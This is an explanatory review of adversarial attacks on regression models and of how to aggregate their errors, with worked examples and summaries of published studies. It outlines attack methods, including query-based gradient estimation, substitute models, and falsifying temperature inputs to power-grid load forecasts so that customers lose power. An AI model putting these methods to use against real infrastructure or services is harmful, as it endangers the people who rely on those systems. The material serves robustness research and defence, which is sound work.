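# Joint attacks on many inputs of a regression model, and how their total error is measured

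## What does it mean to attack a group of inputs?

A regression model takes in a description of one case and returns a number, such as the price of a house, the arrival time of a flight or the steering angle of a self-driving car. In an adversarial attack, someone slightly changes that description to make the number wrong. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks one case at a time. In a joint attack, the attacker plans the changes to a whole set of cases together, with one objective for the set. The damage spreads over many predictions, so measuring the attack's overall effect requires combining their errors into one figure.

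A record is one case, and its input variables, or features, are the numbers that describe it. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) uses flight-control data in which each record is a flight. Each flight has fourteen input variables, including speed, distance, departure delay and airline, and the model outputs a refined estimate of the arrival time.

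The attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only the records given to it. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) distinguishes these prediction-time attacks from attacks on the training data, where the attacker corrupts the examples used to build the model.

### One record and one small change

A record x is a list of numbers, and f(x) is the model's prediction for it. The attacker adds a perturbation e, a list of the same length, to x, so the model returns f(x+e) instead of f(x). The difference f(x+e) − f(x) is the deviation.

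An attack is meaningful only if e is limited, because a change that turns a cottage into a mansion should raise the predicted price sharply. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) first require that the people running the system do not notice the change. They then replace this requirement with one a computer can check, that the size of e must not exceed a number ε.

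"Size" here means a norm, and three norms are the most common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the variables. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one variable. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), they are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The choice of norm is an assumption about the attacker. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every variable by up to ε at once, while under an ℓ1 limit, changing one variable more leaves less room to change the others.

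A single limit on how far an attacker can move the input variables makes no sense if one is in metres and another in years, so researchers rescale the variables first. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, normalised the variables and then let the attacker move each by less than 0.1. Gupta and colleagues also build a rescaling into the limit, using a matrix that typically holds the covariances of the input variables.

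What is the worst perturbation within the limit? For a neural network this is a hard question, because f can bend in complicated ways. The usual way round it is to look at the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, where it is nearly flat, and to use the first-order estimate

f(x+e) ≈ f(x) + g·e.

The gradient g lists, for each input variable, the rate at which the prediction changes when only that variable changes. The product g·e is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and e. If the model has several outputs, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces g, with one row of derivatives per output. To compute g directly, an attacker must know the model and its parameters. Such an attacker is called white-box.

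With the estimate in hand the worst case takes one line. The product g·e equals the length of g times the length of e times the cosine of the angle between them, so under an ℓ2 limit ε the attacker does best to use the whole limit and point e along g. The prediction then rises by about

ε‖g‖₂,

and the perturbation that achieves it is e = εg/‖g‖₂. Reversing e gives a fall of the same size.

The other two limits work the same way, but with different norms of g. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every variable by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g, and the change is ε times the sum of the absolute entries, ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the variable with the largest absolute entry, and the change is ε times that absolute value, ε‖g‖∞. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are called dual to each other, and *Regularization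 properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) notes that the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. All three cases follow from Hölder's inequality. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives perturbations that reach the inequality's bound and remarks that most adversarial attacks are based on it.

The estimate is exact for a linear model, and *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives a closed form for the worst perturbation of linear regression under any norm. The attacker's goal there is the squared error against the true value, so upward and downward pushes of equal size are no longer equally good, and the best perturbation pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it already errs. For a smooth curved model, the estimate's error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size, so the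 estimate is good for small ε but gets worse quickly as ε grows. It also doesn't guarantee a limit on the change in output, which requires a bound on how steep the model gets anywhere within the attacker's reach. Nguyen and Raff point out that if the output never changes by more than K times the size of the input change, no perturbation of size ε can move it by more than Kε.

An attacked prediction can be wrong relative to the true value or relative to the model's original prediction. Gupta and colleagues use the true value where they have it, so that their method still works on a model that is not very accurate. The true value is often unavailable, so Balda and colleagues assume that the unperturbed prediction is about right. But if the prediction equals the true value, the squared error is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a method that increases the error by following the gradient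 has no direction to follow. They therefore start from a random point nearby. Measuring against the true value also assumes that altering the record does not change its true value, which Nguyen and Raff concede is not strictly so. The deviation defined above avoids both problems because it compares only the model's own predictions.

### No boundary to cross

Many of these ideas come from research on classifiers, models that assign a label such as "stop sign" or "spam". A classifier divides the space of possible records into regions, one per label, and the border between two regions is its decision boundary. An attack succeeds when it moves a record across that boundary. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) studies models that predict a steering angle, and it defines a successful attack for both kinds of model. For a classifier, the altered image must receive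 a different label from the original. For a steering model, the predicted angle must shift by at least θ, a threshold that a person has to choose because the model does not define one.

Balda et al. and Gupta et al. both observe that regression has no natural margins, and Yu, Yu et al. (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, add that it has no formal definition of an attack. Nguyen and Raff's explanation is probably the best. A classifier should ideally ignore a tiny change in its input, but a regression model's output has to change, since a house with one more square metre should cost slightly more. A changed prediction therefore can't count as a failure in itself, and deciding that it changed too much requires a numerical threshold.

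One option is to set a threshold and count an attack as successful if the error passes it. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) do this for driving models in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, where they call the limit on the deviation the adversarial threshold. They still had to leave out some well-known attacks on classifiers. DeepFool, for instance, searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a regression model has none. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) face the same obstacle in *DTP-Attack* with models that predict the paths of vehicles, and their threshold serves as the boundary between successful and failed attacks. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a study of models that rate the emotions in music, the attack keeps adjusting the perturbation until the squared error or the correlation with the human ratings passes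 a preset limit, or until it runs out of iterations.

A threshold is convenient, but it discards information about the size of the deviation. If θ is 0.5, deviations of 0.51 and 50 both count equally as successes, while a deviation of 0.49 doesn't count at all. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's artificial fog moved the predicted steering angle by nearly one radian (almost 60 degrees) on average, which is far more informative than a success rate would be.

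Other definitions use no threshold. Yu and colleagues take the point within the limit that makes the output deviate most. The attacker may also want to push the output in a particular direction. In *UniAda* (2026), for example, the attacker can try to make a driving model predict a larger steering value and so turn right. The attacker may also aim for a particular value. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), the attacker tries to move each prediction towards twice the average of the training data. On a data set of Californian house prices, a perturbation limit of 0.2 was enough to reduce the average distance from that target from 2.27 to 0.36.

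How error is measured matters more for a set of records than for a single one. With a classifier, the obvious total is the number of flipped labels. With regression, there is no such count unless someone first chooses a threshold for the deviations, so the definition of the attack must include how the deviations are added up.

### Columns and rows

"A group of inputs" can mean several variables or several whole records, because "input" can refer to either. In a table of the data, each row is a record and each column is an input variable.

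In their section "Attacking a group of inputs", Gupta and colleagues use "inputs" to mean columns. Their attacker changes some of a record's variables and leaves the others alone, for example because a change of airline or aircraft category would be easy to spot. Balda and colleagues study similar attacks, which they call single subset attacks. Each pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, so an attacker who may change only one pixel can change a group of three variables.

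A group of inputs can also mean many rows, such as the records of all the flights that land at an airport in one day. The wider question is how an attacker should vary the changes from flight to flight, and what their combined effect would be. An attack may well involve both rows and columns. For example, an attacker might control three columns in two hundred rows, such as the departure delay, speed and distance of every flight of one airline.

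Perturbing many rows does not by itself make an attack joint, though. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, observes that many robustness studies let the attacker perturb every data point in the test set. Nguyen and Raff test their models in a similar way, as do Gupta and colleagues. They attack each record separately and report the average, which describes the model's weakness over the whole set even though they don't plan the attack across records. The attacker in *INTARG* also chooses which records to attack. It tracks the forecasting model's uncertainty and perturbs only time steps where the prediction interval (the range the model gives for its forecast) is wider than has recently been typical. The perturbation at each chosen step still comes from a standard single-record method.

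### The joint problem

Take n records x₁, …, xₙ with perturbations e₁, …, eₙ, and write dᵢ = f(xᵢ+eᵢ) − f(xᵢ) for the deviation of record i. The general problem is to

maximise A(d₁, …, dₙ) over all (e₁, …, eₙ) in C.

C is the set of combinations of perturbations the attacker can carry out. A is the aggregate, a rule that turns the n deviations into one number, such as the mean of their absolute values or their signed sum.

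Four arrangements cover most cases. With own budgets, each perturbation has its own limit, ‖eᵢ‖ ≤ ε, regardless of what the attacker does to the other records. With a pooled budget, the whole set shares one limit, for instance ‖e₁‖ + … + ‖eₙ‖ ≤ B, and the attacker decides how to divide it. With a common perturbation (called "universal" in the literature), the attacker makes the same change to every record, so all the eᵢ are equal. In the fourth arrangement, one input feeds many predictions, as when a network predicts a colour for each pixel of a grey photograph. There is then only one e, and it causes all n deviations.

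A problem stated as a joint attack may reduce to separate attacks on each record. This happens when each record has its own budget, each prediction depends only on its own record, and A never falls when one of the deviations grows in absolute value. Let Dᵢ be the largest absolute deviation that the attacker can cause in record i alone. No joint plan can push any record beyond its Dᵢ, so none can raise A above its value for deviations of sizes D₁, …, Dₙ. The attacker reaches that same value by attacking each record separately.

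Linear regression shows this in a formula. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) considers the average squared error over n records when each perturbation has the limit δ, and the worst case comes out as

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢ·β| + δ‖β‖)²,

where yᵢ is the true value, β the list of the model's coefficients and ‖β‖ the norm dual to the one in the limit. Each term of the sum contains one record's error and the same fixed extra. Nowhere does one record's term depend on what the attacker does to another. It is an average of n single attacks.

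A joint attack is more than that only if C, A or the model links the records.

In C, a pooled budget links the changes made to different flights, because whatever is used on one flight is no longer available for the others. Requiring the same perturbation for every flight links them more tightly, since a change that works on one flight may be useless or even counterproductive on another.

A can tie the records together even if each has its own budget. Suppose an attacker wants the total value of a property portfolio to be wrong in either direction. The attacker has to choose one direction for the whole portfolio, because overvaluing one house offsets undervaluing another. An attacker who wants to reduce the correlation between predictions and true values has to change the predictions relative to one another, because raising them all by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, however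 large the amount.

Finally, a model may use the same input for several predictions, such as a noon temperature reading to forecast electricity demand at one, two and three o'clock. An attacker who falsifies this reading to raise the first forecast cannot avoid changing the other two.

### Three records to calculate with

A small invented example makes the differences between the arrangements easy to compute. A model predicts one number from two rescaled input variables. Its gradient is different at each of three records, so the model is not linear. Each record has an ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

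The gradient at record 1 is (3, 4), which has length √(9+16) = 5, so the largest deviation is about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The perturbation that causes it is 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08), which gives 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The same calculation applies to the other two records.

| Record | Gradient g | Length of g | Perturbation that raises the prediction most | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
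| 2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −0.1) | 0.2 |

The attacker can lower a prediction by the same amount by reversing the signs of the perturbation. Records 1 and 2 are equally sensitive, and the perturbations that raise their predictions most are nearly the same. Record 3 is less than half as sensitive. Its prediction does not change with the first variable (to first order) and rises only when the second variable falls.

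## Who would attack many predictions at once, and what can they control?

The calculation with three records assumed that the attacker knew the gradient at every record, had access to all three, and faced a limit of 0.1, which was not justified. Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model. In the joint problem, the attacker's goal determines the aggregate A and the attacker's capabilities determine the set C, so any result about joint attacks depends on the threat model.

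### What does the attacker want?

An attacker who only wants to make a forecasting service unreliable can aim for general inaccuracy and doesn't need to care whether a given prediction is too high or too low. The attacker in *INTARG* has this goal and targets forecasts of household electricity use.

The direction of the errors starts to matter once somebody acts on the predictions. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studies forecasts of electricity demand, or load. A grid operator uses tomorrow's forecast to decide which generators to run. If an attacker raises the forecasts, the operator pays for generators that nobody needs. If the attacker lowers them, too few generators may be ready, and the operator may have to cut off some customers (load shedding). In both cases the attacker pushes every hour's forecast in the same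 direction, so A is close to a signed sum.

Other attackers want the model to predict particular values. In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, Levin, Meng and colleagues trained a network to estimate body mass index from a photograph of a face, then altered photographs to move the estimate into a chosen range. An estimate between 18.7 and 24.9 makes a person look healthy to an insurer, while one between 30 and 40 could sabotage someone else's application. They changed each pixel value by at most about 5 out of 255. They attacked each photograph separately, which works as well as a joint attack here because one applicant's estimate doesn't affect another's. Attackers can also target the uncertainty a model reports. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* includes attacks that reshape the whole distribution of outcomes a model predicts.

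An attacker may also want to harm one subgroup. Suppose a buyer lowers a model's valuations in only one district of a city. The average error over the city barely changes, but the sellers in that district lose a lot of money.

### Poisoned training data

All of these attackers leave the model unchanged. An attacker who can alter the training data can change the model too, which is called poisoning. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates poisoning in load forecasting. It raises or lowers a random k per cent of the historical load values by p per cent, then fits the forecasting model to the result. Raising the values leads to overestimates and economic losses, while lowering them imitates an attempt to cause blackouts. The simulated attacker does not optimise the false data.

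Poisoning changes the model's coefficients, so it distorts predictions even for records the attacker never touches, and the distortion lasts until somebody retrains the model on clean data. A prediction-time attack normally affects only the predictions that use the altered records, and it ends when the attacker stops. Poisoning therefore affects many predictions almost by definition, but it is a different mathematical problem because the attacker searches for a harmful set of training examples instead of a perturbation for each record.

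The two are harder to tell apart if an operator keeps retraining a model on its recent inputs. A false load reading supplied today to distort tomorrow's forecast could become a training example next month.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

The formulas for the worst perturbation use the gradient, so an attacker needs white-box access to the model to apply them. Grid operators have good reason to keep their models' parameters private, so an attacker may not have this access. But operators usually get their weather forecasts from an outside service, and Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who can alter the forecast temperatures without knowing any of the model's parameters. Using Swiss load data, they tried two ways to compensate for the missing gradient.

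One is to estimate the gradient by asking the model questions. The attacker moves input variable k up by a small amount δ, then down by δ, and computes

(f(x + δuₖ) − f(x − δuₖ)) / 2δ,

where uₖ is a list of zeros with a 1 in place k. Doing this for every variable within reach gives an approximate gradient, and the attacker takes a small step according to its signs and repeats.

The other is to train a substitute model on historical data, compute a white-box attack on it, and apply the resulting perturbation to the real model's inputs. This works if the two models are similar enough.

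When temperatures were wrong by at most 4°F, the average percentage error of a recurrent neural network rose from 1.58% to 9.82% with the substitute model and to 11.68% with estimated gradients. Two other kinds of network had errors of about 9% to 13% under attack. Estimated gradients caused about as much error as a white-box attack on the same model, so keeping the parameters secret gave very little protection.

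However, Chen and colleagues trained the substitute on exactly the same data as the real model, and they concede that other data could weaken the attack. Both methods also assume that the attacker knows what family of model the operator uses. Estimating gradients requires access to the model's outputs, which may be realistic for commercial forecasting services. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) also assumes this access, on the grounds that load forecasting increasingly runs on cloud platforms that an attacker can query without breaking in.

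With fourteen input variables, however, one step of gradient estimation takes 28 queries for one record and 5,600 for 200. An attacker who trains one substitute model can reuse it for every record, which is a practical reason to plan an attack for the set as a whole.

For a defender, the white-box assumption is still a sensible precaution, since an attacker who knows less can't do more damage than the best white-box attack within the same limits. But a joint attack also requires knowledge of the other records, and this requirement gets much less attention. In the joint problem, the attacker sees all n records at once. In *INTARG*, the attacker knows the model completely, but data arrive minute by minute and only a recent window is visible. The attacker has to decide about each minute before seeing the next one, and so can't plan an attack that is optimal for the whole day.

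### How many records are within reach?

*INTARG* also limits the share of time steps that the attacker may alter. With under 10% of steps attacked, the paper reports errors of up to 2.42 times the baseline, but it computes this error over the attacked steps only. Suppose the factor is relative to clean forecasts and the clean error is the same at every step. With 10% of steps attacked, the root mean squared error over the whole series then rises by a factor of only

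√(0.9 + 0.1 × 2.42²) ≈ 1.22.

The paper's reasoning about which steps to attack is also hard to follow. It treats a wide prediction interval as a sign that the model is confident, although it explains elsewhere that intervals widen when demand is volatile.

An attacker who can alter only some of the records must also choose which ones to alter. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, using a standard test grid with 14 connection points, or buses. The operator forecasts the load at each point where customers draw power, and the attacker can falsify the temperature inputs to only some of these forecasts.

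The attacker works greedily, starting with the point whose neighbouring lines and generators are closest to their limits. For each point, they compute one perturbation that raises the forecast and another that lowers it, and keep whichever is more likely to change the generator schedule. Each forecast has its own inputs, but the attack is still fully joint because the grid links the consequences. A false forecast at one point may be harmless unless a line elsewhere is already nearly full.

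No load shedding occurred with clean forecasts. An attacker who knew the grid and could perturb forecasts by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days, and compromising a single forecast was enough on over 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the grid had to pick points at random and needed more of them, but still caused load shedding.

In these simulations, the operator fixes the set of running generators a day ahead and can't start more when demand turns out higher than expected. A real operator sometimes could, so the counts of bad days are probably too high. Unlike the attacker who poisons random load values, the attacker in these simulations optimises against the model, and also against the grid when they know it.

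### Groups who coordinate

An attacker who controls many records can sacrifice some of them to increase the total error. This is harder for a group of people who each control one record, because each member presumably wants something for their own record and can't transfer their allowed perturbation to anyone else. Each member therefore normally has a separate perturbation budget, though members can share knowledge of the model.

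Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, tested how much that helps. They studied image classifiers, not regression models, and the group's aim is benign. Its members want correct labels for their images, which belong to classes that the classifier often mislabels. The platform never retrains the model and reveals only the probabilities the model assigns to each label.

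Each user may send the platform B queries, so n users have nB between them. They use these queries to label public images, train five substitute models on the answers, and average the models' outputs. For each badly served class, they then compute one small perturbation that makes the substitutes recognise images of that class. Every member adds the perturbation for their class to their own image before uploading it. Users who join after the initial queries don't need to send any more.

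Bhange and colleagues compared the pool with users who each attack alone, using their own queries on their own image. They used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, to represent the affected users. For each B, they looked for the smallest pool that matched the solo users' accuracy and divided its size by B to get the number of members needed. They tested two solo methods, SimBA and the more efficient Square Attack.

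| Solo method | Queries per user (B) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with pooling | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 5 |
| SimBA | 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 3 |
| SimBA | 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 6 |
| SimBA | 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | no pool is enough |
| Square Attack | 100 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 83 |
| Square Attack | 200 | 81.1% | 82.9% | 55 |
| Square Attack | 500 | 84.4% | 83.3% | 37, as reported |

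Pooling queries works better than attacking alone when each person has few queries. A group of three to six is enough to outperform solo users running SimBA at every budget up to 2,500 queries per person. Beyond that, the group's success rate levels off at about 83%, because one perturbation has to work for every image in a class, while a solo user can keep adjusting until their own image works. Solo users can reach 97.9%, but they need about 2.3 million queries in total, compared with about 22,000 for the group to reach its maximum.

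The group can be small largely because it is compared with SimBA, a weak solo attack. Against Square Attack, the group needs 83 members at 100 queries each. At 500 queries, Bhange and colleagues write that 37 members can still beat the solo attack, but their averages put solo users slightly ahead, 84.4% to 83.3%. It is therefore too strong to conclude that a handful of people is enough, although the group still uses fewer queries in total.

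Pooling queries to train a substitute should work much the same way in regression, and the load forecasting attack with a substitute model already showed that perturbations can transfer between regression models. The shared perturbation is more doubtful. A regression model has no classes, so members would have to agree on whether to raise or lower their predictions, and one perturbation would have to move all of them that way. The platform also might not tolerate it. A photo site's operator presumably wants correct labels, but a lender has no reason to welcome a group of applicants who all raise their own credit scores.

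The same perturbations can also cause errors. Bhange and colleagues applied them to images of other classes and measured how often the classifier gave the wrong label that the perturbation favours. This happened 65–85% of the time on face photographs labelled by gender, while the intended, corrective use succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The gap was much wider on the CIFAR images.

### Traffic jams without traffic

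One person can also pose as many users. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart through Berlin with 99 smartphones in it, each with its own SIM card and running navigation, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Weckert (2020) writes in *Google Maps Hacks* that this turned a green street red, so that the app sends drivers another way. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the jam disappeared from the map if the cart stood still.

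This was a demonstration, and the phones only supplied false data. The artist didn't optimise anything against Google's method of estimating traffic. The evidence is largely his own account and video, and he has kept the date secret to protect the accounts he used. Still, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) quotes a good-humoured reply from Google that doesn't dispute the story, and reports that others have repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones. He got the idea from a real incident at a May Day demonstration, where a dense crowd on foot showed up on the map as a huge jam without anyone attacking it.

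Collecting 99 phones required borrowing from friends, renting, and more than a year of planning. The same attack takes far fewer resources in software. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) worked out how the navigation app Waze communicates with its server and wrote scripts that report the positions of cars that don't exist. They ran 1,000 of these cars on one ordinary server, using 2% of its processor capacity. When they moved simulated cars at 15 mph along an empty Texas highway, a traffic jam appeared on the live map within five minutes and lasted for the whole hour of the test. To avoid affecting real users, they worked at night on deserted roads and stopped if one came near.

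On an empty road, one slow virtual car was enough. Where real drivers report normal speeds, the attacker has to outvote them, so Wang and colleagues sent slow and fast virtual cars down the same road and inferred how Waze combines their speeds:

estimate = (speed of the larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of the smaller group) / number of cars.

Suppose three false cars report 25 mph and two real drivers report 65. The plain average is 41 mph, just above the 40 mph at which Waze marks a highway as congested. The inferred rule gives the majority more than proportional weight, so the result is (25 × 3 + 41 × 2)/5 = 31.4 mph and the map shows a jam.

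Like the handcart, this was a demonstration on a live service. Wang and colleagues also learned the rule, which the artist had not. They could have used it to calculate the attack that took the least effort, but they just had their cars drive slowly.

The two cases are good evidence that one person can supply a great many false records to a working service, but they provide little evidence about how easily a small perturbation can fool a regression model. They also differ somewhat from the joint problem of the previous section. In both cases many records feed one estimate, whereas a house-price model makes a separate prediction for each record. The rule inferred for Waze is also a weighted average, and nothing in it suggests a trained regression model.

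### Is a small perturbation the right limit?

A norm limit on the attacker's changes represents the need to go unnoticed. In the load forecasting papers, different norms correspond to different checks the operator might run, such as counting the altered entries, measuring the average change, or measuring the largest change.

This makes sense if someone else has a good idea of what the record should contain. An operator can compare a temperature forecast with one from another weather service, and an insurance clerk may look at the photograph. Even then, the value of ε is often a guess. Chen and colleagues argue that a change of 5°F could pass inspection because the altered temperature curve still looks similar to the original. That is weaker evidence than a test with a detector, and a forecast that is several degrees too warm for days might well make someone suspicious.

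The limit makes much less sense if the attacker is the source of the record. A virtual car has no true speed, so there is no original x from which to measure a perturbation. Reporting 15 mph on a 65 mph highway differs greatly from what a real driver would report there, but it is an ordinary speed for a car. A car that jumps between distant places, or a thousand cars at one internet address, ought to reveal the attacker. But Wang and colleagues ran all their cars from one address, and nothing interfered with the test.

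The same goes for a seller who describes their own house to a pricing model. The seller can safely add twenty square metres if nobody measures the house, but adding even one is risky if a public register lists the floor area. For such an attacker, C should contain every record consistent with what the operator can check, with a penalty for each lie and each extra record. C should also allow invented records, since the joint problem as stated only lets the attacker alter n existing ones. The operator can add checks in response, which turns the attack into a game between the two.

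Results for small ε therefore fit an attacker who tampers with data that other people can check. If the attacker can lie freely about all the variables, the worst case is at least as bad and possibly far worse. The first-order estimate can't measure how much worse, because it is reliable only close to the original record.

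## How is the error of many corrupted predictions added up?

The same set of corrupted predictions can count as a serious attack or as no attack at all, depending on the aggregate A. Three records, each with a true value of 0, are enough to show this.

| Record | True value | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Deviation d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −1 |

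The clean error of record i, meaning its error before the attack, is cᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Its error under attack is aᵢ = f(xᵢ+eᵢ) − yᵢ, so aᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢ. The true values are all 0 here, so each prediction equals its error. The attack made the predictions for records 1 and 3 worse and happened to improve the one for record 2.

### Error against the truth

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors,

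MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ|.

In the example it is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33 before the attack and (3 + 1 + 5)/3 = 3.00 after it. The root mean squared error squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end,

RMSE = √((1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ²),

and it rises from √7 = 2.65 to √(35/3) = 3.42.

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Raising an error from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the sum of squares, while raising one from 4 to 5 adds 9. Either change adds 1 to the sum of absolute errors. Other things being equal, an attacker who wants a high RMSE and can alter only a few records therefore gains most by picking those that the model already gets badly wrong.

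Neither measure shows how far the attack moved the predictions. For squared errors, the exact relation is

mean of a² = mean of c² + 2 × mean of c·d + mean of d²,

which in the example is 11.67 = 7 + 2.67 + 2. The middle term is positive if the attack tends to push predictions further in the direction in which they already err. It is negative if the attack tends to correct them, and then the RMSE can fall even though the attacker has moved every prediction.

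*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on models that estimate a driver's drowsiness from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The attacks tried to raise each estimate by at least 0.2. With neural networks trained separately for each of 15 drivers, one attack raised the average estimate by 0.2, from 0.372 to 0.572. The RMSE rose only half as much, from 0.136 to 0.237, so someone who saw only the RMSE would underestimate the shift. The formula explains the difference. If the clean errors average about zero, the middle term vanishes, and a uniform shift of 0.2 gives an RMSE of √(0.136² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24.

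### Deviation from the model's own prediction

Gupta and colleagues also compare each attacked prediction with the model's own earlier output. They call the average the fooling error,

E = (1/n) Σᵢ |dᵢ|,

with a norm in place of the absolute value if the model has several outputs. In the example it is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33, twice the rise in MAE, because the fooling error counts the improvement to record 2 as damage. The rise in MAE can never exceed the fooling error, since no error can grow by more than its prediction moves. The two are equal only if every prediction moves directly away from its true value.

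The fooling error averages the deviations between the original and corrupted predictions, so it needs no true values. The misclassification rate is a close counterpart for classifiers. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) defines it as the share of predictions that change under attack and notes that, unlike accuracy, it needs no true labels.

The paper also lists accuracy before and after the attack, which is useful because a measure that doesn't use the true values cannot show whether the model was accurate to begin with. The steering models in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* have a clean RMSE of 0.09 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that always predicts 0, or straight ahead, has an RMSE of 0.207 on the same images. No attack can change that model's output, so its fooling error is zero. A defence that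 only makes a model less responsive to its inputs would look good on this measure for the same reason.

Attacked predictions can be compared not only with the true value or the model's own output, but also with the average outcome for records like the original one. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* uses this average because two houses with identical records can sell for different prices, and no model could predict the difference from the records. On average, the worst error against the actual outcome exceeds the worst error against this average by at most the typical size of the unpredictable part of the outcome.

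The paper also connects this measure to the deviation. It adds the model's clean squared error, without the unpredictable part, to the largest squared deviation the attacker can cause, averaged over records. The squared error under attack lies between one fifth of this sum and twice the sum. This range is wide, but the clean error and the deviation together give a rough idea of the attacked error, which neither does alone.

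### A percentage that leaves out the improvements

The third measure that Gupta and colleagues use is relative. For each record, they divide the growth in the error by the sum of the old and new errors,

sᵢ = (|aᵢ| − |cᵢ|) / (|aᵢ| + |cᵢ|),

and then compute

SMAPE = (2/K₊) × (sum of the positive sᵢ),

where K₊ is the number of records with a positive sᵢ. They call it the symmetric mean accuracy percentage error. Forecasters use the same abbreviation for a different formula, which compares forecasts with actual values.

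In the example, the three values are 2/4 = 0.50, −1/3 = −0.33 and 1/9 = 0.11. Only records 1 and 3 have positive values, so the measure is (2/2) × (0.50 + 0.11) = 0.61. Averaging over all three records would instead give (2/3) × (0.50 − 0.33 + 0.11) = 0.19.

Noise makes some predictions worse and others better, but the SMAPE averages only over those that got worse, so even harmless noise looks damaging. On data about red wine quality, random noise slightly lowered the MAE, from 0.47 to 0.46, yet the SMAPE was 0.34, not far below the 0.41 for a deliberate attack of the same size. A study that uses this measure should at least state what share of the records K₊ covers.

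Another problem is that the division makes the measure most sensitive to predictions that were almost perfect. If the clean error is zero, sᵢ is 1, its highest possible value, whether the attacker moves the prediction by a thousandth or by a thousand. In the example, record 1, whose error grows from 1 to 3, contributes more than four times as much as record 3, whose error grows from 4 to 5.

Ordinary percentages have a similar weakness near zero. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) reports that an attack changed a steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, a difference of 47.5%. The same two-degree change would be 800% if the original angle were −0.25 degrees, and 5% if it were −40 degrees. Degrees are the better unit for steering because zero is just the middle of the scale. Percentages make more sense for house prices, since an error of €10,000 matters more for a cheap house than for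 an expensive one.

### The worst record

An average can look harmless while a few predictions go badly wrong. The opposite choice is to ignore every record except the worst and report the maximum,

maxᵢ |dᵢ| or maxᵢ |aᵢ|.

In the example, the largest deviation from the clean prediction is 2, on record 1. The largest error relative to the truth rises from 4 to 5, on record 3. Which record is worst therefore depends on whether the corrupted predictions are compared with the clean predictions or with the truth.

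The mean, the root mean square and the maximum belong to one family of measures, calculated by raising each absolute deviation to a power q, averaging the results, and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the mean absolute deviation, and with q = 2 it is the root mean square. As q grows, the largest deviations count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. For the three records, the values are 1.33, 1.41 and 2. The mean never exceeds the root mean square, which never exceeds the maximum. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* covers every q from 1 to infinity in one theory.

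A small mean error can include a few very large errors, and the published spread sometimes reveals them. Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained a steering model on foggy images to protect it from their artificial fog. The fog then moved the retrained model's predictions by 0.2 ± 0.7 radians, a mean of about 11 degrees. If 0.7 is the standard deviation, as is usual, the root mean square is √(0.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. A deviation's size can't be negative, so a spread more than three times the mean implies that the fog hardly moved the prediction on most images but moved it a great deal on a few, which are the ones a passenger would mainly care about.

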